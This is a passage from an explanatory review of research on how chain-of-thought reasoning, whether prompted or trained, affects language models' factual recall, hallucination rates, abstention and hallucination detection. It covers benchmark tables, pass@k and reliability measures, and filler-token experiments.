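We can also run the test in the other direction, by telling a trained model to reason. If training has already taught it to reason as well as it can, the instruction should add nothing. Ma and Hewitt added the phrase "think step-by-step" to the instructions for four reasoning models. The models answered factual questions from memory, taken from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (which come from real Google searches), and solved competition problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives their scores without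 and with the phrase, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1% → 61.2%* | 30.7% → 32.0% | 80.9% → 80.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 55.1% → 56.1%* | 28.0% → 28.7% | 85.8% → 84.8%* |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.7% → 12.8% | 7.4% → 7.6% | 64.9% → 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8% → 91.5%* | 57.0% → 58.1%* | 90.4% → 91.6%* |

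Recall improved in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 points on average, while three of the four models got slightly worse at mathematics. Ma and Hewitt conclude that the models don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, which had mostly rewarded mathematics and code and so taught the models the reasoning those subjects need. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that the phrase might do harm in mathematics because a specialised model already writes full solutions, and outside guidance may conflict with how it normally solves problems.

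GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this account. It gained 1.2 points on MATH, slightly more than on either set of factual questions, so the phrase seems to have helped it generally. Ma and Hewitt ran it at medium reasoning effort, and the phrase may just have made it think longer. Results from GPT-OSS-20B hint at this. After they trained that model further on trivia questions, the phrase still slightly improved its recall and lengthened its average chain on TriviaQA from 107 tokens to 119.

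The extra phrase has a small effect compared with the models' default reasoning. When Ma and Hewitt forced the open models to answer factual questions with an empty thinking block, scores fell by 6.9 points on average, about nine times the gain from adding the phrase.

A more specific prompt may do better. Zhang and colleagues' structured prompt raised seven of the eight reasoning models above their direct scores on PopQA. For example, R1 rose from 51.3% to 56.9% and Kimi-K2.5 from 59.7% to 68.2%. Some of the gain could come from formatting, because PopQA answers had to match the expected text exactly. On the medical codes, the same models gained at most about two points, and some scored lower. Perhaps they had already learned to work through a classification step by step, which resembles solving a problem, but had not learned an equally good way to search for an isolated fact.

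### What it means when a prompt closes the gap

When the structured prompt brings an instruct model close to its reasoning counterpart, most of the facts must already have been in the instruct model's weights, because the prompt doesn't contain the answers. For example, Kimi-K2.5's instruct version got 29% of the medical questions wrong on all three attempts with the direct prompt, but only 6% with the structured prompt. The share it got right on all three attempts rose from 60% to 78%.

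Other work supports this. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't reliably recall directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning brings out simple facts a model otherwise almost never produces. They also found that a false statement in the reasoning makes a false answer more likely. These findings fit Kambhampati's idea that the chain helps the model recall what it has stored, and that someone else could write the words that trigger the recall.

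But whoever writes the prompt has to know which steps will help. Zhang and colleagues knew that medical codes form a hierarchy, so they told the model to recall the category first. They wrote different steps for PopQA. R1 had the same short instruction for both tasks and reached the catheter without being given the steps. Someone who asks about a medical code and then about a film director would need to supply a new search strategy each time, possibly without knowing how the subject is organised. On this reading, training gave R1 the ability to choose a strategy, and a prompt that lets V3 match R1 does so by supplying the strategy.

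For questions like these, I think the evidence favours a limited form of that reading. The facts came from pretraining, and the reasoning model finds them with less help. The integration view's stronger claim, that training produces chains no prompt could elicit, has much less support, because the remaining leads are mostly a few points and only three prompts were tested. Even when scores are equal, as with V3 and R1 at 56.9% on PopQA, the totals don't show whether the models got the same questions right.

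We also can't be sure that reinforcement learning made the difference, since part of the lead that R1 and the other reasoning models have may come from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. Their team and Ma and Hewitt each also trained their own models under controlled conditions.

Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are each a single model with thinking switched on or off, which Zhang and colleagues label "Think" and "NonThink", rather than a pair of models from before and after reasoning training. The version treated as the instruct model has therefore already been through that training, and a detailed prompt may bring out what it learned there, like the thinking leakage that Zhu and colleagues found. For this reason, although DeepSeek-V3.1's gap on the medical codes shrank more than any other, from 26.8 points to 2.0 with each version at its best, the result is weak evidence that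 a prompt can replace training.

### Fewer hallucinations, but harder to detect

For someone who only wants fewer wrong answers, a prompt that achieves most of the trained model's improvement may be enough. However, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found that chain-of-thought prompts often make hallucination detectors less accurate. Many systems use these programs to estimate how likely a model's answer is to be false. Some detectors use the probabilities the model gave its words, some use the model's own rating of its confidence, and others compare several answers to the same question.

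They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing scores 50%. In one experiment, a small distilled version of R1 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A chain-of-thought prompt raised its accuracy from 54.6% to 77.4%, but lowered the AUROC of a detector based on the answer's probability from 71.8% to 64.2%. The model writes a chain supporting its answer before giving it, so it assigns the answer a high probability even when the answer is wrong.

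The same thing can happen when the model rates its own certainty. Cheng and colleagues describe a question about Walter Matthau's first film. When the model was prompted to break the problem into parts, its output listed IMDb and Wikipedia as its sources, and its stated certainty in a wrong answer rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Asking the question many times was more revealing, because the model occasionally gave the right answer, *The Kentuckian*, and the disagreement between answers showed that they were unreliable.

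AUROC fell in 440 (57%) of the 768 combinations of model, prompt, dataset, scoring method and detector. The share varied by detector. SelfCheckGPT-Prompt, which has a model judge the answer, got worse in 68 of its 96 combinations, while EigenScore, which compares repeated answers, got worse in 48 of 96. Three of the four models were small, with seven or eight billion weights, and none was a leading commercial model.

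Chain-of-thought prompting makes the remaining errors harder to spot, but this is rarely a reason to avoid it. In the MMLU example, the prompt halved the number of wrong answers. Without the prompt, a detector would have had to catch half of the wrong answers to leave as few. The difficulty of spotting errors matters more where people trust whatever the detector lets through.

The chain itself may contain the missing signal. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that when models that interpret images think before answering, their uncertainty over the final answer is a misleading sign of hallucination. Their uncertainty over the words of the chain worked well, with an AUROC of 78.6%. *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) improved several detectors for reasoning models by removing irrelevant and repetitive steps from the chain before checking it. Both methods need the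 raw chain, so outsiders can't use them on the leading commercial models.

Training may also make a model better at judging its own answers. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) told both instruct and reasoning models to reason about a question, reason about how sure they were, and then state their confidence. The reasoning models' stated confidence was more accurate in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a version of the model distilled from R1 had similar accuracy, at 71.8% and 72.7%. But the instruct model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 12.9 points on average, compared with 4.2 for the distilled model. More accurate confidence would help a model abstain when it is likely to be wrong.

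Yoon and colleagues trace the improvement to reasoning models considering alternatives and backtracking. When the researchers put examples of this slower style in the prompt, the instruct models' confidence also became more accurate.

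## Checking whether correct answers are reliable or lucky

A chain of thought can raise a model's score without improving its recall. Suppose a model gets 100 factual questions wrong in direct mode, and gets 25 of them right with a chain. The chain may have helped it recall 25 facts, which it now gets right every time. Or it may only have made the model's guesses more varied, so that it gets each of the 100 questions right on one attempt in four. With one answer per question, the score is about 25 in both cases. With eight answers per question, the model with better recall is right at least once on 25 questions, and the guessing model on about 90. If a question counts only when at least seven of the eight answers are right, the model with better recall still scores 25, and the guessing model almost certainly scores 0.

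Both models give 75 wrong answers in every 100. If the model with better recall learned to abstain on the questions it can't answer, it would stop hallucinating and keep its 25 correct answers. The guessing model can't answer any question reliably, so it would have to abstain on all of them.

Ma and Hewitt ran into this ambiguity when they used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B's chain-of-thought reasoning on TriviaQA. The model's score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which it hadn't trained on. But its reasoning didn't look clearly better. The trained model often stated the right answer sooner, and Ma and Hewitt remark that it sometimes seems to guess more accurately after brief reasoning. They scored one answer per question, so the results don't show how consistently the model would repeat its correct answers.

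### The chance of at least one correct answer

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model is right with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

We don't know $p$, and putting the observed share of correct answers into this formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard estimator, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021 for testing models that write code, draws $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the $c$ correct ones:

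$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ answers, picked from the $n$, that contain no correct answer. Say a model answers 8 times and is right twice, and we want pass@4. There are 70 ways to pick 4 answers from 8, and 15 of them use only the six wrong ones. The estimate is 1 − 15/70 = 0.786, whereas the simple formula with $p$ = 2/8 gives 0.684. The estimator is right on average because each group of four is a fair sample of four attempts.

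Researchers average pass@k over all the questions in a test. At k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy, and at large k researchers use it to estimate which questions a model can get right at all. But a question gets full credit for one correct answer, no matter how many wrong ones the model also gives. For example, someone guessing a person's birthday at random would hit the right date within 256 tries about half the time.

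### The chance of being right nearly every time

Calderon and colleagues therefore also measured how consistently models answer correctly. They took 8 answers to each question and treated the share that were correct as the model's chance of success on that question. They then used the binomial distribution to estimate the probability that at least a fraction $p$ of 8 new answers would be correct, where $p$ is a threshold the researcher picks. A question passes if that probability is above one half, and the measure, written "correct ≥ p", is the share of questions that pass.

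If a question gets 4 correct answers out of 8, its estimated chance of success is one half. The probability of at least 1 correct answer in a fresh set of 8 is then 1 − 1/256 = 0.996, so the question passes if the threshold is 1. If the threshold is 7, the question fails. Of the 256 equally likely patterns, 8 have exactly seven correct answers and 1 has all eight, so the probability of at least 7 is 9/256 = 0.035.

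| Correct out of 8 | pass@4 | Likelihood of at least 1 in 8 | Likelihood of at least 7 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.786 | 0.900 (passes) | 0.0004 (fails) |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.996 (passes) | 0.035 (fails) |
| 7 | 1 | above 0.999 (passes) | 0.736 (passes) |

For thresholds in eighths, a question passes if the model got at least that many of its original 8 answers right, so a threshold of 7/8 requires at least 7. A low threshold measures availability, meaning that the right answer turns up at least occasionally, and a high one measures reliability, which Calderon and colleagues call robustness. Pass@4 barely distinguishes a question that a model gets right half the time from one it gets right seven times in eight.

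### Facts that models store but can't recall

This measure was part of a larger study of whether models get facts wrong because they never stored them or because they stored them but can't recall them. Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 models.

The researchers counted a fact as encoded, or stored, if the model could supply it in its original context. For example, one passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, lists three of its founders and breaks off at "along with bassist". A model has encoded the fact if it continues with Bobby Paterson more than half the time, or if it gives that name when the passage ends in a question. The model had to respond without thinking, so that it couldn't work out the answer.

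A model counted as knowing the fact if it answered each of four questions correctly more than half the time without the passage. Two questions asked for the bassist, and two named the bassist and asked for the band. The models answered all four both with and without thinking. The table shows the results for four models as percentages of all facts. It leaves out the few facts (under 1%) that a model knew only with thinking and had apparently not encoded.

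| Model | Source of the chain | Not encoded | Encoded, never recalled | Recalled directly | Recalled only with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Training | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | Training | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompt | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Prompt | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 |

GPT-5 had stored 95% of the facts but could directly recall only 62%. Less than 5% of responses were refusals or too vague to grade, so when the model failed to recall a fact, it nearly always gave false answers.

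With a chain of thought, the models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't know directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Each question needed only one fact and little reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has stored. It helped most with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20.1 points for facts from the least visited fifth of pages and by 11.3 points for facts from the most visited fifth.

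Prompted chains recovered less. The table implies that GPT-4.1 recovered 34% of the facts it had encoded but didn't know directly, and Gemma 3 27B 21%. None of these recovery figures subtracts the facts that a model knew directly but no longer knew when it used a chain.

### Trained chains against prompted chains

Calderon and colleagues considered whether thinking might only make the models' answers more varied. More variety would make it more likely that at least one of eight answers was right, but it couldn't make a model more consistent. They compared "correct ≥ p" with and without a chain of thought for 12 of the models, across the full range of thresholds.

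The chain raised both availability and reliability for GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both Gemini 3 models, which were all trained to think. Varied guessing can't explain an increase in both. For three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, a prompted chain raised availability but lowered reliability, meaning they found more right answers occasionally but fewer consistently. A prompted chain modestly raised both for GPT-4.1.

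On the patch view, a trained chain should do no more than a good prompt would. But in the Gemma models, the prompt had a different and worse effect. This is better evidence for the integration view than a gap in accuracy would be, because it suggests that training changes how the chain helps. Calderon and colleagues think the benefit may require dedicated training, but they call the pattern suggestive, not conclusive, because the model families also differ in size, data and other training.

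A prompted chain of thought made GPT-4.1 somewhat more reliable even though it had no dedicated training in thinking, so the Gemma models may have been too weak to use one well. A better prompt might also have helped them. The structured prompt made Kimi-K2.5 more consistent on medical codes, although that model had already been trained to reason.

### Solving fewer problems more often

We can find out what training adds to a chain by having the model write one before and after training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics, code and problems with images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared pretrained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning alone, so fine-tuning on chains couldn't affect the results. They gave both versions the same prompt, with no worked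 examples.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the versions before reinforcement learning) overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, the largest base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in code, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because a program has to pass a set of tests.

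A wrong chain can still end in the right answer to a math problem, so Yue and colleagues read the chains for the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model produced at least one sound chain for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25.

Accuracy can rise while pass@k falls because training concentrates probability. For example, a base model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training might change these rates to 90% and zero. Average accuracy would rise from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model only one. Yue and colleagues saw this kind of shift on Minerva. After training, there were more problems that a model solved nearly every time and more that it never solved, but fewer that it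 solved 10% or 20% of the time.

They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones. This supports the patch view only if someone can pick out the one good answer. A programmer can do that by running tests on 128 programs, but a person who asks a factual question usually can't tell which of 128 answers is true. If only one is, the other 127 are hallucinations. For that person, training that makes the right answer come first is an improvement, even if the base model could have produced it eventually.

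Distillation had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on R1's chains beat its base model at every k, so a distilled reasoning model may well solve problems that its base model can't.

### Replies to the large-k result

One objection is that pass@k at large k measures the wrong thing. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose a close relative of the "correct ≥ p" measure: $G(\tau)$, the share of problems that a model solves at least a fraction $\tau$ of the time. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of it:

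$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

As k grows, the weight moves towards very low thresholds. The weighted average threshold is $1/(k+1)$, or about 0.4% at k = 256, so pass@256 mostly reflects problems that a model solves once in a few hundred tries. On a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, an instruct model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts.

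However, the same model was more reliable after GRPO. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the share it solved at least 80% of the time rose from 1.1% to 12.0%. The share it solved at least 20% of the time also rose, from 14.9% to 22.7%.

The loss at large k may also come from training for too long. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same math problems for 20 rounds. Between rounds 5 and 20, accuracy on two harder sets barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They explain the drop by noting that if a model gets even one of eight rollouts right, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already $1 - (7/8)^{256}$, or practically 1. More training on the problem can hardly raise that number,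 but it can narrow the range of answers the model tries.

They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, though a larger number became unsolvable. So a model can learn to solve new problems even as the total falls. When they trained only on problems with no correct rollouts, pass@256 on difficult sets rose above the base model's.

Ordinary GRPO gets no signal from such problems. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore first fine-tuned models on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of their ability. They then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated both steps twice more. Averaged across five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But some of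 the new reasoning came from the stronger model, so the result fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation and doesn't show that reward alone can do the same.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes one way that reward alone could extend what a model can do. The chance of completing a long chain is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time finishes about one chain in a thousand. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it finishes about one in three. This argument has little bearing on recalling a single fact, which may take only one step.

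Higher accuracy doesn't have to reduce coverage either. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a base model alongside its trained version on 120 AIME problems, where training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write, but used the trained model's word wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next word, about 4% of the time. This mixture recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy, and at k = 256 it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

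In the same experiment, the researchers forced the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did. This one-word cue, which is very close to a prompt, recovered 35% of the gain from training. Most of the rest depended on choices that the trained model made later in the chain. The researchers couldn't reproduce those choices with fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait".

Other work narrows the disagreement. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps when a model's most common answer is correct, and does harm when the correct answer is present but less common than a wrong one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. Training may bring out new behaviour when the task is near the edge of the model's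 ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to Yue and colleagues' view, finding that in arithmetic, training changes the model's outputs but not how it internally represents its errors.

### The same pattern in factual recall

Most of this debate concerns mathematics. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on facts. They used reinforcement learning to train three small instruct models to answer directly, without a chain of thought. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training, so the models couldn't have learned the answers from it. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by about 15 points on average. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 30.2% to 46.4%.

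After training, the models often did as well in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32 before. By 256 attempts, the untrained models had usually caught up, so they could already produce most of the facts. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among the questions where the untrained models' most likely answer was wrong, training corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 right answers in the sample, but only 6–13% of those with none. Training brought no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, where the models were rarely right to begin with.

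For single facts, reinforcement learning can turn an occasional right answer into the model's first choice. The models' direct answers improved, so not all of the benefit depends on a chain of thought. This counts against both the claim that reinforcement learning works by teaching models to reason and the view that chain-of-thought is a prompting patch.

### Why thinking can still extend what a model recalls

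Gekhman and colleagues found what at first looks like the opposite of Yue and colleagues' result. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off. Thinking raised pass@k throughout, and the gain often grew with k. On a corrected subset of SimpleQA, thinking nearly doubled some of Qwen3-32B's scores. The gain probably didn't come from breaking questions into parts, because about nine in ten questions in that subset needed only one fact, and the more complex ones didn't clearly benefit more.

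The results are compatible because the two teams varied different things. Yue and colleagues compared two sets of weights and let both models write a chain of thought. Gekhman and colleagues used one set of weights, already trained to reason, and compared its answers with and without a chain of thought.

| Work | Kept the same | Varied | Result at large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | A chain in both models | Weights, before and after training | Base model catches up and overtakes |
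| Yang and colleagues | No chain in either model | Weights, before and after training | Untrained model usually catches up |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Weights, after training | Chain on or off | Thinking stays ahead |

A single model could show both patterns. Suppose it never recalls a certain fact without a chain, recalls it 2% of the time with a prompted chain, and recalls it 40% of the time with a chain after being trained to reason. In 256 attempts with a chain, it would almost certainly recall the fact at least once both before and after training, so training would seem to add nothing. But if we compared the trained model with and without its chain, recall would seem to depend entirely on the chain.

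A higher pass@k could still come from more varied guessing, as it seems to in Gemma 3. Gekhman and colleagues give other evidence against this explanation from experiments that replaced the chain with meaningless text or a list of recalled facts. Calderon and colleagues also found that thinking made Gemini 2.5 Pro more reliable. They didn't test Qwen3-32B, where thinking raised pass@k the most, so some of its gain may be luck.

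## Removing or replacing the chain of thought

A model may write a chain of thought before every answer without needing it. To test whether the model needs the chain, researchers remove or alter it, leave the trained model's weights unchanged, and measure how the answers change. Suppressing the chain by using direct mode measures its whole effect. Replacing it with filler of the same length separates the effect of the words from the effect of the extra computation that comes with them. Keeping only some of the chain, such as the facts it mentions, shows which parts matter.

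Because these tests compare a trained model only with itself, they can show how much it depends on its chain of thought, but not whether training produced a better chain than prompting would have.

### Switching thinking off

A recent comparison found that thinking made models worse at noticing when they didn't know something. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, wrote 300 questions about features of the video game Minecraft that its wiki documented only after March 2025. They found no sign that the models had learned the answers in training, so the right response was to admit not knowing. They also asked 700 questions answerable from older wiki pages.

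They ran 13 models in both modes. Without any wiki pages to consult, thinking made 8 of the 13 significantly less likely to admit that they lacked the answer, and made none significantly more likely. The rate of admitting this fell by an average of 14 percentage points across all 13. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the most, from 45.0% to 6.7%. Its accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 23.8% to 38.5%, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement.

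The models more often denied that the thing in the question existed than invented an answer. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides (the answer is 4). Qwen3 32B, in thinking mode and given some older wiki pages, replied that the game has no such item and that the armor would therefore provide 0 points. When Thakur and colleagues counted denials like this as abstentions, their findings about thinking changed. But the model had no way of knowing whether the item existed, and it told the user something false, so it seems right to count a denial as a hallucination.

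When the models could read five passages from the older pages, the effect of thinking varied by model. Thinking raised Qwen3 8B's rate of "I don't know" answers from 35.0% to 63.4% but lowered Gemma 4 31B's from 83.3% to 65.0%.

The effect of thinking on ordinary factual questions also varies by model. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, ran six models on SimpleQA in direct and thinking modes. For the two GPT-5 models, "direct" means the lowest effort setting, at which they produced no reasoning tokens. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published shares of correct and wrong answers. Each cell gives the figure for direct mode, then for thinking mode.

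| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 95% → 90% |
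| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% | 92% → 91% |

With thinking, GPT-5 answered more questions, and a much larger share of its answers were right. Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell by 47 points because it declined far more questions. It didn't get any more questions right, and nine in ten of the answers it still gave were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted more questions and were wrong about as often per attempt, so they hallucinated more.

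Qwen3-8B's improvement also depended on an instruction in the prompt to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know". When Zhao and colleagues left that instruction out, Qwen3-8B answered more than 90% of the questions wrongly even in thinking mode. With the instruction, it got 77% wrong without thinking and 30% wrong with thinking. Apparently the model mostly ignores the instruction unless it writes a chain of thought first. GPT-5 mini had no such instruction in the experiment, yet it abstained on 37% of questions when it could think and on 3% when it couldn't. Its tendency to abstain must have come from training rather than the prompt, but it nearly disappeared without the chain.

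Wrong answers can also increase when a model improves, because it attempts more questions. FRAMES has questions that take several steps, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. In direct mode, GPT-5 answered 14.6% of them correctly and 10.4% wrongly, and declined the rest. With thinking, it answered 64.9% correctly and 15.4% wrongly, so the share of its attempts that were wrong fell from 42% to 19%.

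Models also committed to an answer more often with thinking on in a related task, detecting hallucinations in other texts. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Qwen3 models caught more hallucinations and answered "uncertain" less often when thinking was on.

### Thinking for longer

Even if some thinking helps with recall from memory, more thinking mostly doesn't help further. Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of thinking in 14 models and found no consistent gain in accuracy for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort and scored about the same.

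Longer thinking did change how often the models answered. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points between low and high effort, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini's share fell by 4.4 points. In 93% of the cases where it stopped giving a wrong answer, it abstained instead of finding the right one.

The chains suggest how a model can become more confident in a guess as it reasons. In one, gpt-oss-20b first writes that the American AI society AAAI recognised a researcher "maybe in 2005". It then mentions checking his CV, which it cannot access, and ends up fairly confident in 2005, which is wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also report that the wrong final answer first appears 46% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort.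 The high-effort chains were more than eight times longer, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more words than at low effort, but the amount the model wrote after reaching that answer increased more.

This effect isn't universal. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, but that a larger reasoning budget didn't raise the rate. In its tests, the same gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort, although at the higher settings it often ran out of tokens before finishing. In the December 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 got 77%, 78% and 79% of questions right at its three highest effort levels. Its net scores were 64, 65 and 67, so its share of wrong answers stayed at about 12–13%.

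There is a mathematical reason why longer thinking has limits. Zhao and colleagues consider a question $c$ whose right answer $A$ can't be worked out from anything else, such as a birthday. Call the trained model $\hat{p}$ and its final answer $\hat{R}$. Then

$$I(A; \hat{R} \mid c) \le I(A; \hat{p} \mid c)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The model writes the chain from its own weights, so the chain can't contain more information about the birthday than the weights do. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. If there are $m$ equally likely answers,

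$$\Pr(\hat{R} \ne A \mid c) \ge 1 - \frac{I(A; \hat{p} \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

Suppose the weights hold no information about a birthday, so the mutual information is zero. With 365 possible dates, the model must fail to give the right one at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. (The bound is loose. A random guess would fail 99.7% of the time.)

The theorem counts an abstention as a failure, so it doesn't establish how often the model will hallucinate. Thinking may still help when the weights contain the fact but the model has trouble retrieving it. The limit also doesn't apply if the model can look things up. With a search tool, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on a set of hard search questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its wrong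 answers by more than 10 percentage points.

### Corrected and spoiled answers

The difference between two average scores doesn't show how many individual answers changed. Wang and colleagues compared the direct and thinking modes of five sizes of Qwen3, question by question, on TriviaQA. They counted the questions that went from wrong in direct mode to right with thinking ("corrected" in the table) and those that went from right to wrong ("spoiled"). All figures are percentages of all questions, and the scores and net gains follow from their counts.

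| Model | Direct score | Corrected | Spoiled | Thinking score | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.70 | 12.32 | 5.38 | 31.64 | 6.94 |
| 4B | 39.79 | 12.15 | 5.83 | 46.11 | 6.32 |
| 8B | 52.18 | 11.74 | 7.50 | 56.42 | 4.24 |
| 14B | 59.11 | 10.45 | 6.75 | 62.81 | 3.70 |
| 32B | 61.19 | 10.22 | 6.27 | 65.14 | 3.95 |

Thinking raised the eight-billion-parameter model's score by only 4.24 points, but it changed whether the answer was correct on 19% of questions. It corrected about a quarter of the model's wrong direct answers and made about one in seven of its right ones wrong.

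Missing knowledge can't explain the spoiled answers, because the model gave the right answer directly and a wrong one after thinking. When Wang and colleagues read these chains, they often found phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". The model had started with a correct answer, looked for alternatives, and confused one person or event with another. The researchers then built MARGO, a training method that compares each chain with the model's direct answers.

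Some of the changes may be due to chance, though. If a model has an even chance of getting certain questions right in either mode, taking one answer from each mode will make a quarter of those questions look corrected and another quarter look spoiled, although thinking made no difference. To find out how much of the 7.50% is due to thinking, one would have to run direct mode twice and count the right answers that turn wrong between runs. The net gain is less affected, because chance changes in the two directions cancel out on average.

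### Filler in place of the chain

A chain of thought gives a model both text it can refer back to and more computation before it answers. The network computes at every token, and later tokens can use the results. Even several hundred tokens of meaningless filler therefore give the model more opportunity to process the question.

Gekhman and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash write its chain of thought, replaced the chain with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 26.2%, up from 20.6% in direct mode. On EntityQuestions, which contains simple questions such as who wrote a given book, accuracy was 55.4%, up from 45.7% in direct mode.

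That gain could have come from thinking mode itself. If a model's training contained more examples with thinking than without, the model might answer better in that mode, whatever the thinking block contained. So they also tested the model in thinking mode with the filler sentence written only once, which added almost no computation. It did consistently worse than with the full-length filler, so the length itself helped.

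One question was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. In direct mode, the model said 2019. With its own chain it correctly said 2018, although the chain had only restated the question and planned a web search that the model couldn't carry out. It also said 2018 when filler of the same length replaced the chain, but it got the year wrong when the replacement was a single "Let me think."

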